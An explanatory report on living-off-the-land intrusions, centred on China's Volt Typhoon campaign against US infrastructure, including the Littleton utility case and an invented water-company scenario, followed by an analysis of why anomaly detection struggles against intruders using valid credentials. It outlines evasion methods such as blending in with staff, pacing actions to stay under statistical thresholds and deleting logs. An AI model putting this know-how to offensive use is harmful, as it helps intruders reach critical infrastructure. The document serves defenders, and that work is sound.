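# Living-off-the-land intrusions and whether stronger defences make attackers quieter

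## What is a living-off-the-land intrusion?

Living off the land (LOTL) means carrying out a computer intrusion with tools and accounts that already exist on the victim's systems. The intruder logs in with a real password, then uses the programs that the organisation's own staff use to manage its machines, and plants little or no malware (software written to do harm). In *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024), the US National Security Agency (NSA) names China and Russia as states whose hackers often work this way. The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that got into American infrastructure.

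Some of these intrusions last for years, which raises the question of whether stronger defences force intruders to hurry and make noise, or whether intruders just learn to be quieter.

Sources differ on what the term covers. *Survivalism* (Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, 2021) counts any program "with a recognised legitimate use" that helps an attack, even if the attacker brought it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in joint guidance with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners (hereafter CISA (2024)), calls it "semi-LOTL" when an intruder uploads a genuine Microsoft tool that the machine lacked. This report uses the term only for the use of tools already on the machine. Intruders mix methods, so it makes more sense to ask how much an intrusion relied on such tools than whether it did.

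### The parts of a network

An endpoint is a computer that people use or services run on, such as a laptop or a server. Many organisations install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their endpoints. It records what programs do, raises alerts, and can block a program or isolate the machine.

An edge device is an appliance at the network's boundary, such as a firewall, router or VPN gateway (which lets staff connect from home). CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) says outsiders can reach these devices from the public internet, which makes them natural entry points. Edge devices usually cannot run EDR. The security company TrendAI attributes this to their stripped-down or proprietary operating systems, and notes that many of them keep their files in memory, so a restart can erase evidence of a break-in.

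Valid credentials are passwords, keys or session tokens that the system accepts as belonging to an authorised user. A session token is a piece of data that keeps a user logged in from one page to the next. An account's privileges determine what it can do, and administrator accounts have the most. The most valuable target on a Windows network is the domain controller, the server that checks every user's password and stores them all in scrambled form.

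Logs are the records that machines keep of logins, program launches and connections. A baseline is a record of normal activity that defenders use to judge what is unusual. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. A saboteur targeting a utility would ultimately want to reach its OT.

### What each stage leaves behind

The research organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts intruder behaviour into fifteen goals, but five stages are enough to follow an intrusion.

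| Stage | Typical traces with malware | Typical traces with built-in tools |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A malicious attachment or downloaded program | A successful login |
| Gaining privileges | A password-stealing program | A copy of the password database, or an opened file that contained a password |
| Moving between machines | The same unfamiliar program on several computers | Remote sessions between computers |
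| Staying | A hidden program that contacts an outside server | An account whose password still works |
| Acting on the goal | A program that wipes, encrypts or sends out files | Copied files and altered settings |

Defenders can share the traces in the middle column. Once one victim identifies a malicious file, defenders everywhere can search for its digital fingerprint, a kind of clue that security staff call an indicator of compromise. The fingerprint of a Windows administration tool doesn't reveal an intruder, because it is the same on a healthy network as on a compromised one. The tool also carries Microsoft's signature, which CISA warns can lead defenders to assume that it is safe whoever uses it.

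The right-hand column holds plenty of evidence, but only someone who knows what the organisation's staff normally do can interpret it.

### An invented intrusion at a small utility

Imagine a water company with forty office computers, one IT administrator, and an outside contractor who looks after the pump-control software. Most of the steps in this invented intrusion resemble ones that CISA describes.

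One evening an intruder logs in to the VPN gateway with the contractor's password, which the contractor had also used on a website that later leaked it. The intruder is far away but connects through a home router in a nearby town. The router is part of a relay network, a set of hacked devices through which an attacker routes traffic to hide its origin. The gateway logs a successful login by the contractor, from a plausible place and at a time when the contractor often works.

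The intruder now looks around, using ordinary Windows programs that list users, computers and network settings. The administrator uses the same programs to troubleshoot problems such as a broken printer. If the company has EDR, it probably records these commands without raising an alert, because alerting on every one would give the administrator too many warnings to review.

A maintenance script on a shared drive contains the password for the account that runs the nightly backups. Nobody has changed the password in four years. When the contractor's account opens the script, the log gains one more entry showing that the account opened a file it had permission to open. The backup account has broad access because backup software must be able to read everything it copies.

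With that account, the intruder opens a remote session on the domain controller and copies the password database. Backup software copies that database too. A careful analyst might question a copy made at nine in the evening when the backups run at two in the morning, but a company with one IT person has no analyst. The intruder then works on cracking the passwords on their own computers, where the utility has no logs.

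The intruder keeps their access without installing anything. Every few weeks they log in as a different employee, confirm that the password works, and leave. Each login looks like somebody checking email from home.

Months later they use the administrator's account to reach the one computer that connects the office network to the pumps. They copy some engineering drawings, study the control screens and change nothing. The log shows the administrator's account connecting to the pumps by the route administrators are supposed to take. Every log entry from the intrusion correctly records which account did what, but not who was using it.

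### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "living off the land" dates from 28 September 2013, when two security researchers gave a talk at DerbyCon, a hacker conference. Both had worked on government red teams, which break into networks with permission to find weaknesses. In *Living Off the Land*, Campbell and Graeber (2013) complained that security products were looking for their tools and that watchful administrators were looking for the researchers themselves. They proposed using what Microsoft had already installed. With PowerShell and other standard Windows tools, they said, an attacker could steal passwords, record keystrokes and spread to other machines "without introducing a single binary", meaning without bringing in any program file. Yet even this founding example relied on PowerSploit, a collection of attack scripts that the intruder has to supply.

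In a second talk at the same conference, *Owning Computers Without Shell Access* (2013), the speaker made much the same argument. Antivirus companies had become better at recognising the usual remote-control programs, so he or she recommended logging in properly and running native Windows commands.

Both talks presented the method as a response to better defences. The speakers broke into networks for a living, so their account deserves some weight. But the evidence is thin, because conference abstracts are written to advertise a technique, and neither abstract has any data on what hostile states were doing or why.

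Twitter users settled on the name "LOLBins", short for living-off-the-land binaries, for the programs used in these intrusions. According to the LOLBAS Project, a volunteer-run catalogue of such programs, 69% backed the name in an informal internet poll.

Barr-Smith and colleagues later examined nearly 32 million samples of Windows malware and found that about 9% used programs of this kind. Among samples tied to advanced groups, many of them state-sponsored, the figure was 26%. They also tried six well-known techniques against ten popular antivirus products, which caught 4 of the 60 attempts. Nine months after telling the vendors, they ran the same attempts again, and the products caught 25. Some vendors explained that stricter rules would raise false alarms about legitimate administrators. Because the study began from malware samples, it could not include intruders who used no malware.

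By 2024 the technique had spread well beyond Windows. CISA describes it on Linux, on Apple computers (where it is called "living off the orchard") and in cloud services, which are computers and software that an organisation rents over the internet. In the cloud, the built-in tools are the provider's own. An intruder can set the provider's automation to run a task whenever some event occurs, or take over an account meant for a piece of software. Such accounts often lack the second login check that human users face. Management software is useful to intruders, as it is to staff, because it can run commands on every machine at once. Some intruders have even used the remote-control feature of the victim's EDR.

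LOTL techniques on network devices were the next to draw wide attention. The security group Cisco Talos called them a "hallmark" of Salt Typhoon, the campaign against American telephone companies that came to light in late 2024. In all but one of the incidents it investigated, the hackers had got into Cisco equipment with legitimate logins, and in one case they kept their access for over three years. They captured passing traffic with the equipment's own diagnostic features. They also wrote a custom program, JumbledPath, to capture traffic remotely and interfere with logging, so this campaign too combined LOTL techniques with custom software.

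The NSA's joint advisory *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (July 2026) describes a simpler method. Hackers from Russia's security service, the FSB, scan the internet for routers that still accept a default management password. They then instruct each router to copy out its own configuration, which may contain more passwords. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Google's incident responders, reports that both spies and profit-seeking criminals abuse native functions.

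### Three kinds of hardening

In this report, hardening means any change that makes a system harder to enter, move through unseen, or stay in. Others use the word more narrowly. For instance, a glossary published by the Aerospace Corporation mostly limits it to work done before a system goes live, and lists detection and eviction under separate headings. The broad sense is convenient as long as we distinguish between these three effects.

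Some hardening keeps intruders out, such as patching, replacing old edge devices, or requiring a login check that a fake website cannot capture.

Some hardening helps defenders notice when an intruder acts. This includes detailed logs stored where an intruder cannot alter them, a baseline of normal activity, and a short list of approved administrative tools with an alert on the use of any others.

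Some defences remove access that an intruder holds but is not using, without anyone having to detect the intruder. They include setting passwords and keys to expire, closing old accounts, and granting administrator rights for an hour at a time instead of permanently. At the invented water company, changing the backup password every month would probably have locked the intruder out of that account before it became useful to them.

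Many measures do two of these jobs. Dividing a network into sections, for example, blocks some movement and also creates crossing points that defenders can monitor. But the distinction matters when asking whether intruders will hurry or hide. Better detection puts intruders at risk only when they act, which gives them a reason to stay inactive. Expiring passwords give them a reason to hurry, because they can lose access while they wait. The two measures probably affect behaviour differently, so there may be no single answer to whether hardening makes attackers quieter.

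### Two hypotheses and two other outcomes

The exposure hypothesis is that stronger defences make intruders act earlier or more visibly. An intruder who expects to lose access next month has a reason to use it now, and an intruder whose quiet route has closed may have to try a noisy one. The adaptation hypothesis is that stronger defences make intruders quieter, as Campbell and Graeber said of themselves.

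Evidence for exposure has to show a change in the intruders' own behaviour. It would be evidence if, after its targets hardened their systems, a group moved from entry to theft or sabotage in days instead of months, started bringing in malware, or switched off EDR. A rise in the number of intrusions caught would not be enough, because better detection catches more intruders even if they behave exactly as before. The same problem affects dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and the discovery of the intrusion, which can fall because intruders got louder or because defenders got better at looking.

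ATT&CK used to group hiding and sabotaging security tools under one heading, "Defense Evasion", but a recent change helps a little here. In April, MITRE split the heading into "Stealth", which covers passing for normal activity, and "Defense Impairment", which covers breaking defenders' tools (*Updates*, 2026). A shift from stealth to impairment would usually suggest that intruders are becoming more exposed, but an intruder who deletes logs is trying to be quiet, even if the gap gives them away. Cisco Talos advises defenders to look for such gaps.

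Evidence that attackers adapt to stronger defences would be the same group changing how it attacks similar targets after the defences improved. It might use less malware, take fewer actions, leave longer gaps between visits, or blend in better with the staff. If the group was already living off the land before the defences improved, the improvement can't be why it started.

An intruder might also do two other things. One is displacement, a move from a well-defended device or method to a less defended one. For example, fewer intrusions might begin on laptops with EDR and more on routers without it. Displacement can look a lot like adaptation, because an attacker on an unmonitored router is quiet whether or not they have become more careful. To tell the two apart, one has to ask whether the attacker changed how they behave or only where they operate.

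The other possibility is that the attackers give up, in which case activity against the hardened target should fall with no matching rise elsewhere. Defenders want this outcome most, but it is the hardest to confirm, because a group that has left and a group that has become very good at hiding both leave the alert queue empty. Evidence from the attacker's side, such as leaked files or a captured server, could settle it. So could a thorough search of the network years later that finds nothing from the period in question, provided the logs go back that far.

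## What did Volt Typhoon do inside American infrastructure, and how was it found?

Volt Typhoon became public on 24 May 2023, when Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries published reports on it. The group works for the Chinese state, according to Microsoft (2023), and had been active since mid-2021. Its victims in Guam and elsewhere in the United States included communications companies, manufacturers, utilities, transport and shipping firms, government bodies and schools.

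The agencies' companion advisory, CISA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*, mostly lists commands and file names for defenders to search for. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published in February 2024, gives a fuller account, describing what American investigators saw while working inside victims' networks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also published it under the same title.

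Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Nine months later, the American agencies had "high confidence" that it was pre-positioning itself on office networks so that it could move into OT and disrupt physical services. The agencies had confirmed break-ins mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. Some victims were small organisations with weak security that served larger organisations or important locations.

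The agencies found signs that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years. That puts the earliest break-ins around the start of 2019, more than two years before the starting date Microsoft gave.

### From the edge device to the control systems

The agencies saw much the same sequence across victims. The hackers first studied the target from outside, learning how its network fitted together, what security it had, how its staff normally behaved, and who ran its IT. They probably used this knowledge to blend in. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, when a login would have looked odd.

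They usually got in by exploiting a software flaw in an edge device. CISA names equipment from Fortinet, Ivanti, Citrix, Cisco and NETGEAR. The flaw was often already known, and the hackers used attack code that others had published. They could also find and use zero-days, flaws the manufacturer hasn't yet fixed. In one case they likely broke into a Fortinet firewall whose owner had not installed a patch, and the firewall's crash logs contained signs of the attack.

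The hackers often got their next password from the edge device too. A firewall may have its own account on the company's network, and Microsoft saw the hackers extract that account's password and try it on other machines. One victim had left the login of a domain administrator, who controls the whole Windows network, on the device.

The hackers used an administrator's password to open a remote desktop session on the domain controller and get to the password database. Windows locks that file while the server is running, so they used a Windows feature meant for backup software to take a snapshot of the disk, then copied the file from the snapshot. They then took the copy away, probably to crack the passwords on their own machines. Microsoft noted that the stolen copy also gave them a way back in if they lost access.

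Volt Typhoon returned to some victims to steal fresh copies of the database. At one victim the group likely took it from three domain controllers over four years, and at another it took the database twice in nine months. The agencies think the group wanted to keep a supply of working passwords. If so, ordinary password changes forced it to steal the database again, and each theft gave defenders a chance to notice, though the first victim probably had only three such chances in four years.

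Finally, the hackers moved towards operational technology (OT) by trying equipment makers' default passwords. In some cases they also held stolen passwords that would have let them into control systems. At one victim, they entered one control system and could have reached a second.

The advisory's most detailed example, described in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's edition, is an intrusion at an unnamed water utility. The hackers logged in through the VPN with an administrator's password and spent nine months moving between servers, copying files from one and passwords from another. They ended up on a server that managed the utility's virtual machines and was next to its operational technology (OT). There they opened PuTTY, a program for logging in to other machines, and listed its saved connections. These connections potentially gave them access to water treatment plants, wells and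 an electrical substation. The agencies report no attempt to operate any of this equipment.

Otherwise the hackers did very little once they had working accounts. They deleted selected log entries to hide what they had done. But Microsoft saw them adjust and repeat commands, as if experimenting, and at one victim a failed attempt to copy an administrator's browser history left an error in the log. About four months later they went back to the same browser for its saved passwords and the key that decrypts them.

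### The tools they brought with them

Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the NSA, told reporters in March 2024 that the group was hard to identify because it used legitimate credentials and brought no additional malware, according to The Record's *US is still chasing down pieces of Chinese hacking operation*. That describes most of what the group did after entry, but the NSA's joint advisories list exceptions.

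Breaking into a firewall through a software flaw is not living off the land, because it doesn't use the network's own administrative tools. The hackers also brought in software, mainly a customised version of Fast Reverse Proxy, a freely available program that opens a connection from inside a network to an outside server, which lets an intruder reach machines behind the firewall. They gave it file names that resembled parts of Windows and other common software. They also used Mimikatz, a well-known password stealer, and a free forensic program that copies a computer's memory. On one domain controller, investigators found a file that recorded a user's keystrokes and open windows.

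Microsoft calls the custom proxy rare, but it gave defenders something to search for, which a stolen password does not. Microsoft published nineteen file fingerprints for it.

In the earliest detailed cases, the hackers brought in more code from outside. The security company Secureworks investigated three intrusions in 2021 and 2022 and described them in *Chinese Cyberespionage Group BRONZE SILHOUETTE Targets U.S. Government and Defense Organizations*, using its own name for Volt Typhoon. In all three, the hackers planted web shells, small scripts on a web server that run whatever commands an outsider sends them.

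The first case began with a domain administrator's stolen password, at an organisation whose remote-access system required no second login check. Within 90 minutes the hackers had the password database. They split it into files ending in ".gif", to look like pictures, and put them in a public folder on the web server where they could collect them. In the second case they got in through a flaw, probably one already known, in a password-management server. In the third they planted the same web shell on several servers about a year before Secureworks was called in. They also searched a server's records for one of their own internet addresses, apparently to see whether they had left a trace.

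Secureworks concluded that the group favoured web shells for keeping its access, whereas the 2024 advisory lists valid credentials as the method. This could mean that the group became quieter between 2021 and 2024, as the adaptation hypothesis predicts. But Secureworks and the agencies examined different victims, and some of the repeated password thefts in the advisory go back years, so the group may have used both methods all along.

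In the Secureworks cases, the group was already using built-in Windows tools for most of its work in June 2021, so it can't have learned to do so from the publicity of 2023. Secureworks thought that Chinese groups had probably become more careful earlier, after American prosecutors indicted Chinese hackers and security companies exposed their operations, which likely led Beijing to press them to avoid attention. If that is right, the hackers were responding to the risk of being named rather than to better defences at their targets.

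### The Littleton case

The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a utility in Massachusetts, is the best-documented Volt Typhoon victim because its general manager, Nick Lawler, agreed to talk about the intrusion. It supplies power to Littleton, a town of about 10,000 people, and to neighbouring Boxborough. The utility generates no electricity and is not part of the bulk power system, the high-voltage network that connects regions.

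On a Friday afternoon in November 2023, Lawler took a call from a man who said he was from the FBI. The caller told him Chinese hackers had broken into the utility and about 200 other infrastructure organisations, and asked him to click a link sent to his personal email. Lawler thought it was a scam, according to the American Public Power Association, the utilities' trade body. He rang the local FBI office to check but remained unconvinced. On Monday, agents from the FBI and CISA arrived at his door.

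The utility happened to be installing sensors, partly paid for by the federal government, from Dragos, a company that monitors industrial networks. Those already in place had been running for a month or two. Dragos then rushed the rest of the installation, and its analysts found the hackers moving between machines through Windows file sharing and remote desktop sessions, close to the utility's OT.

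Dragos later told a trade publication that the hackers had arrived in February 2023 and stayed for more than 300 days, as reported in SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. Even if they arrived on the first of February, the FBI's call came only about 290 days later, a little over nine months. The longer figure probably includes the month or so after the call, when the utility stayed exposed because federal investigators had asked to keep watching the hackers.

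What the hackers took is less certain. Dragos said the hackers collected data on OT systems and sought operating procedures and the physical layout of the grid, which would help them decide where to strike. Its investigation found that the compromised information included no sensitive customer data. Dragos has not published a list of stolen files, and its case study also advertises its product.

Accounts differ on how the hackers got in. Lawler told Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities* that the firewall had a zero-day vulnerability. The trade body says an outside contractor had failed to install a patch, and a summary on MITRE's *Dark Reading* page describes the flaw as a year old. If a patch existed, the flaw was no longer a zero-day when the hackers used it. The missed patch seems the more likely explanation, and if so, routine maintenance could have prevented the break-in.

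The MITRE summary also says that dividing the network kept the hackers out of OT. This seems inconsistent with the trade body's description of a "flat" network, in which anyone with administrator credentials could reach everything. Dragos lists the mixing of office and OT traffic among the utility's problems. It seems more likely that the hackers could have gone further but had not yet done so. CBS News, in *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing*, reports that the government caught them before they had operational control, and that they had installed no malware.

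After the monitoring ended, Littleton rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's help and separated the important parts from each other. CISA then tested the new defences by trying to break in.

### Who found the intruders

The FBI alerted Littleton to the intrusion, and Dragos's sensors then confirmed it and showed where the hackers had been. Neither Dragos nor the trade body describes any alert from the sensors before the FBI called, and neither explains how the FBI knew. In other cases, too, the victim was seldom the first to notice.

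| Intrusion | Reported length | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|
| Three organisations in Secureworks' report | About a year in one case | Unclear who raised the alarm; Secureworks, a vendor, investigated |
| Customers in Microsoft's report | Campaign active since mid-2021 | Microsoft, a vendor, which notified them |
| Unnamed water utility in the 2024 advisory | Nine months | The agencies do not say |
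| Littleton | Just over nine months | The FBI, an outside agency |
| Owners who contacted the government after the 2024 advisory | Unknown | The victims, after the agencies published search instructions |

The water utility and Littleton may be the same case. In both, the intruders stayed for about nine months in an organisation with links to water and electricity, but the advisory does not name the utility.

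The 2023 advisory credits private companies with identifying the activity and thanks eleven of them by name. A company that monitors thousands of customers is better able than a single utility to find an intrusion with so little malware, because it can notice the same sequence of commands in several places, while the utility sees only one odd login. Joyce said the government had also used AI to find some of the break-ins.

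The owners who came forward are the closest cases here to victims discovering the hackers themselves. An NSA official described them in July 2025, in The Record's *NSA*. They had evidence of the group on their networks and asked for help, but only after the advisory appeared. Publishing the search instructions therefore probably exposed some intrusions by improving the search, not by making the hackers' activity easier to notice.

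All these cases are also ones that somebody found. If the hackers were more careful elsewhere, the reported cases would understate how long they usually stayed and overstate how many tools they usually brought in.

### Spying or preparing for sabotage?

The first investigators thought the group was spying. Secureworks, which had responded to intrusions at American government and defence organisations, concluded that the hackers wanted intelligence. Its staff told The Record, in *Chinese hackers behind Guam breach have been spying on US military*, that the targeted data ranged from personal information to large collections that offered insight into military activity. Microsoft also thought the group intended to spy, but warned of possible disruption.

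By 2024 the American agencies had decided that the targets and behaviour did not fit espionage. Spies normally keep taking information, but at infrastructure companies these hackers stole passwords, looked around and went quiet, returning mainly to check or renew their access. The documents they did take included diagrams of control systems and of the relays and switchgear that route electricity. Joyce said officials' view had changed as they learned more. He thought the aim was to cause "societal panic", so that the United States would turn inward and struggle to support a war in the Pacific.

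David Frederick, the NSA's assistant deputy director for China, said in August 2024 that he saw no reasonable explanation besides pre-positioning, according to Breaking Defense's *NSA's China specialist*. Tim Haugh, a former NSA director, made the same argument about Littleton. He saw no economic advantage or intelligence to gain there, so the access would be useful only in a crisis or a war.

Haugh's point is more persuasive about why the hackers stayed than about why they broke in. Joyce also said that the group scans the internet in bulk for known weaknesses, so it may have targeted Littleton simply because the utility's firewall was unpatched. Diagrams of a power grid are also intelligence that a government might want long before it decides whether to attack. Nobody has published an order to disrupt anything, or a case in which the group did so, and the agencies are inferring intent from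 what the hackers collected and what they left alone.

Later evidence has strengthened the inference. Dragos (2026) reports that a group it calls VOLTZITE, which overlaps with Volt Typhoon, got into American pipeline operations during 2025 and reached the workstations that engineers use to configure machinery. The hackers copied configuration files and alarm data and investigated what conditions would make a process shut down. That knowledge would be of little obvious use to an ordinary spy, although knowing how to trigger a shutdown doesn't mean the hackers could cause lasting damage.

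The two readings also come from different victims. Secureworks described government and defence organisations, while the agencies' 2024 assessment rested on infrastructure companies. One group could easily have both spied and prepared for sabotage. Bamber and Shelley (2026) combine the two readings in *Major Cyber Incident*, describing a long-running espionage campaign that observers believe was preparing to disrupt vital services in a conflict over Taiwan. For infrastructure, preparation for sabotage is the better explanation, and it gives the hackers a strong reason to stay quiet, because saboteurs waiting for a war gain nothing from being active early, whereas spies get some value from each day of access.

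China denies all the accusations, and in May 2023 it called the joint warning a "collective disinformation campaign". An American diplomat said Chinese officials had dismissed them in private talks as a US government ploy to get bigger budgets. Outsiders can't fully check the attribution, because the 2023 advisory lists technical evidence of the intrusions without explaining how the agencies traced them to Beijing. But agencies in five countries and several competing companies have reached the same conclusion, and a budget ploy would not explain the intrusion into Littleton's network.

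### Did the campaign fail?

In July 2025 Kristina Walter, who ran the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told a conference in New York that Volt Typhoon's hackers had wanted to stay in American networks quietly for a very long time so that they could disrupt them when needed. "The good news is, they really failed," she said. She said, without giving figures, that government and industry had found the hackers, worked out how they used legitimate credentials, and equipped everyone else to hunt for them.

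Joyce had said in March 2024 that investigators were "still finding victims". The two statements, made sixteen months apart, could both be true if the government had removed the remaining intruders in between, but later statements make that hard to believe. In February 2026 Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, said that the group was still getting into American infrastructure and that there were compromised sites "we will never find". He thought that some large electricity companies could find and remove the hackers, but that many water utilities never would. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports his comments and adds that US officials think any count of the victims is probably too low.

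Lee sells monitoring to utilities, so he has a commercial reason to be pessimistic, while Walter had an institutional reason to be optimistic. But other sources have since supported Lee's claim that the group remained active. In October 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the group had used a newly discovered relay network to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the operation as three years old, so it was already running when Walter spoke.

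By Walter's test, the group failed wherever somebody found it and removed its access. In some of those places it had succeeded for at least five years before then, and how much access it still has is unknown. Walter also said that Chinese officials "had to yell at their companies" for being potentially "overly sloppy" when they broke into networks. If the known intrusions were found because the attackers were sloppy, they are a poor guide to the ones that nobody has found.

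## Why is an intruder with a valid password hard to detect?

Volt Typhoon's victims rarely noticed the hackers on their own, even though logging in with a stolen password usually leaves a record. Security software searches these records mainly for known signs of an attack or for anything unusual.

### Signatures and baselines

Signature detection compares activity with a list of patterns from earlier attacks, such as the fingerprints of malicious files. It is fast, but it only finds attacks that somebody has already described. An intruder who logs in with a valid password and uses genuine Windows programs may therefore match nothing on the list.

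Defenders can write signatures for suspicious uses of a genuine program, but small changes defeat them. Some Windows commands also work in abbreviated form, so a signature for the full command can miss the short one (CISA, 2024). *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (Drew, Zinar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at the security company CrowdStrike with queries to the directory, the database of users and computers that a Windows network keeps. An intruder who rewords a query from a well-known attack tool gets the same answer, but the tool's signature no longer matches. A looser signature would catch both versions but would also flag harmless queries from administrators.

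Baseline detection, also called anomaly detection, uses software that learns when each account usually logs in, which machines it uses and how much it does there, then raises an alert when activity falls far outside that pattern. It can help defenders catch an intruder with a stolen password, because the intruder may use the account differently from its owner. At the invented water company, it could have raised an alert when the backup account copied the password database at an odd hour.

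Honest people often do unusual things. An administrator stays late to fix a server, or a new employee logs in to ten machines for the first time. Beznosov (2012) warns in *Intrusion Detection* that an attacker can also gradually teach the detection software to treat malicious activity as ordinary. If the intruder was already inside when the software learned what normal looks like, their logins are part of the baseline.

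### The arithmetic of false alarms

Axelsson (2000) showed that even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when intrusions are rare. People tend to overlook this because they judge a detector by its accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Suppose 1,000,000 administrative commands are run on a large network each day, and 10 of them come from an intruder. If a detector catches 90% of malicious commands and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones, it will raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day. An analyst who opens one of these alerts at random has less than a 1% chance of finding the intruder.

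In general, if *b* is the fraction of commands that are malicious, *d* the fraction of those that the detector catches, and *f* the fraction of harmless commands that it flags, then

share of alerts that are true = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here *b* is 0.00001. Since *d* can't exceed 1, a decent share of alerts will be true only if *f* is roughly as small as *b*.

| Malicious commands caught | Harmless commands flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
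|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.0009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

Even a detector that catches every malicious command can flag only about one in 111,000 harmless commands (0.0009%) for half its alerts to be true.

Axelsson's original figures, which Beznosov reproduces, were slightly more favourable, with 20 malicious records in a million. If a detector caught every malicious record and had a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, about two thirds of its alerts would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2% would be. Axelsson thought most people would lose faith in an alarm well before that point, probably by the time half its alerts were false.

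The worked example treats every command separately, which makes detection look harder than it is. An analyst needs to find only one of the ten commands, and software can group alerts by account. If nine alerts concern the backup account and the false ones are scattered over hundreds of other accounts, the backup account will stand out. But the example also assumes that the intruder is active every day, which makes detection look easier than it is. An intruder who logs in once a month leaves the analyst with about thirty days of false alarms for each day of real activity.

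### Blending in

An intruder who knows what behaviour a detector treats as normal can try to imitate it. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) showed how this works against pH, a detector that monitored the requests programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file. pH learned which short sequences of requests each program normally made and treated unfamiliar ones as suspicious. Wagner and Soto called an attack that used only familiar sequences a mimicry attack. The attacker could wait for a moment when the malicious requests would look normal, or pad them with requests that did nothing. Wagner and Soto rewrote an existing attack this way, and pH did not detect it.

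They assumed that the attacker knew how the detector worked and could guess most of what it had learned. That is reasonable for standard software, which behaves much the same on every computer with the same setup. An intruder who imitates a company's staff has a harder task, because every company works differently and learning its habits takes effort. Volt Typhoon apparently learned some of this before breaking in. But an intruder living off the land already uses the same tools as the staff, so part of the imitation takes no extra effort.

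Mimicry also has limits, because waiting for the right moment doesn't help if an action never looks normal. Wagner and Soto note that a patient attacker's power depends on how precisely the detector has learned normal behaviour. A detector with a precise baseline can therefore restrict intruders without raising an alert, because they have to avoid whatever would trigger one.

They also expected attackers to learn to evade any detector that became popular, so that its success "may lead to its own downfall". This prediction is an early version of the adaptation hypothesis. Their experiment shows that an attacker can adapt to a detector, but not that real intruders do.

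### Slowing down

Even an intruder whose actions all look ordinary adds to the total number of actions, which a defender can count. Suppose the intruder needs 100 actions, such as opening files or connecting to other machines. The daily number of such actions on the network has a standard deviation of 20, so a typical day is about 20 above or below the average.

If the intruder does everything in one day, that day's count is 100 above average, or 5 standard deviations. If daily counts follow a normal distribution, a count that high would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million days.

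If an intruder spreads 100 actions over 25 days, they add only 4 a day, which is 0.2 standard deviations when the daily standard deviation is 20. A defender can add up all 25 days to get the full excess of 100, but the ordinary daily variation adds up too. Because the ups and downs partly cancel out, their standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days, reaching 20 × √25 = 100. The total excess is therefore only 1 standard deviation, which is unremarkable.

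For *A* actions spread evenly over *n* days, with a daily standard deviation of *s*, the signal is *A* / (*s*√*n*). The last column of this table assumes the software raises an alert when the total is at least 3 standard deviations above average, which would happen by chance about 0.13% of the time.

| Days taken | Extra actions a day | Combined signal | Chance of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 98% |
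| 4 | 25 | 2.5 | 31% |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6% |

The price of slowness is time. To halve the signal, the intruder has to take four times as long.

This calculation assumes that each day's variation is independent of the day before and that the average stays the same. It also assumes that the defender knows that average, adds up exactly the right days, and only counts actions. In a real company, busy days tend to cluster, so the ups and downs cancel out less and the intruder is even harder to detect.

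Counting something narrower can reverse the result. Suppose the defender counts only the files that one account opens, and this number normally varies by 2 a day. If the intruder uses that account for all 100 actions, the signal is 100 / (2 × 5) = 10 even when the actions are spread over 25 days. Combining several measurements also helps. Nine independent measurements with a signal of 1 each give a combined signal of 3, though related measurements add less. If an action never happens in normal work, such as a payroll clerk's account connecting to the pump controls, a single instance is enough to reveal the intruder, so going slowly doesn't help them.

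Longer records help only against an intruder who stays active. If the intruder stops after 100 actions, extra days of logs add noise. An intruder who continues at 4 actions a day produces a signal that reaches 3 after 225 days and 5 after 625 days. In principle, a defender with several years of logs could expose an intruder who was active throughout. But a company hires people and changes its software over that time, so the average will change. Detection software that keeps updating its baseline will also come to treat four extra actions a day as normal.

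### How well do the detectors work?

Early research focused on judging single commands. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (Ongun, Tian and colleagues, 2021) used commands that Microsoft's security software had recorded on customers' computers. Analysts labelled 1,987 of them, covering five Windows programs that intruders often misuse. The researchers turned each command's text into numbers and trained a classifier on them. The classifier scored 96% on a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that were true, and it wrongly flagged about 2% of the commands.

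Simple rules had already picked out all the labelled commands as suspicious, so it would be unfair to the system to apply its 2% false-alarm rate to everything a network runs. At that rate, a million commands a day would produce 20,000 false alarms. The result shows only that software can help sort suspicious commands, not that it can find an intruder in a whole network's activity. When a human analyst checked the cases the system rated most uncertain or unusual, the system's verdicts were right 58% of the time in the first round and 73% in the third, after it had been trained on the analyst's answers.

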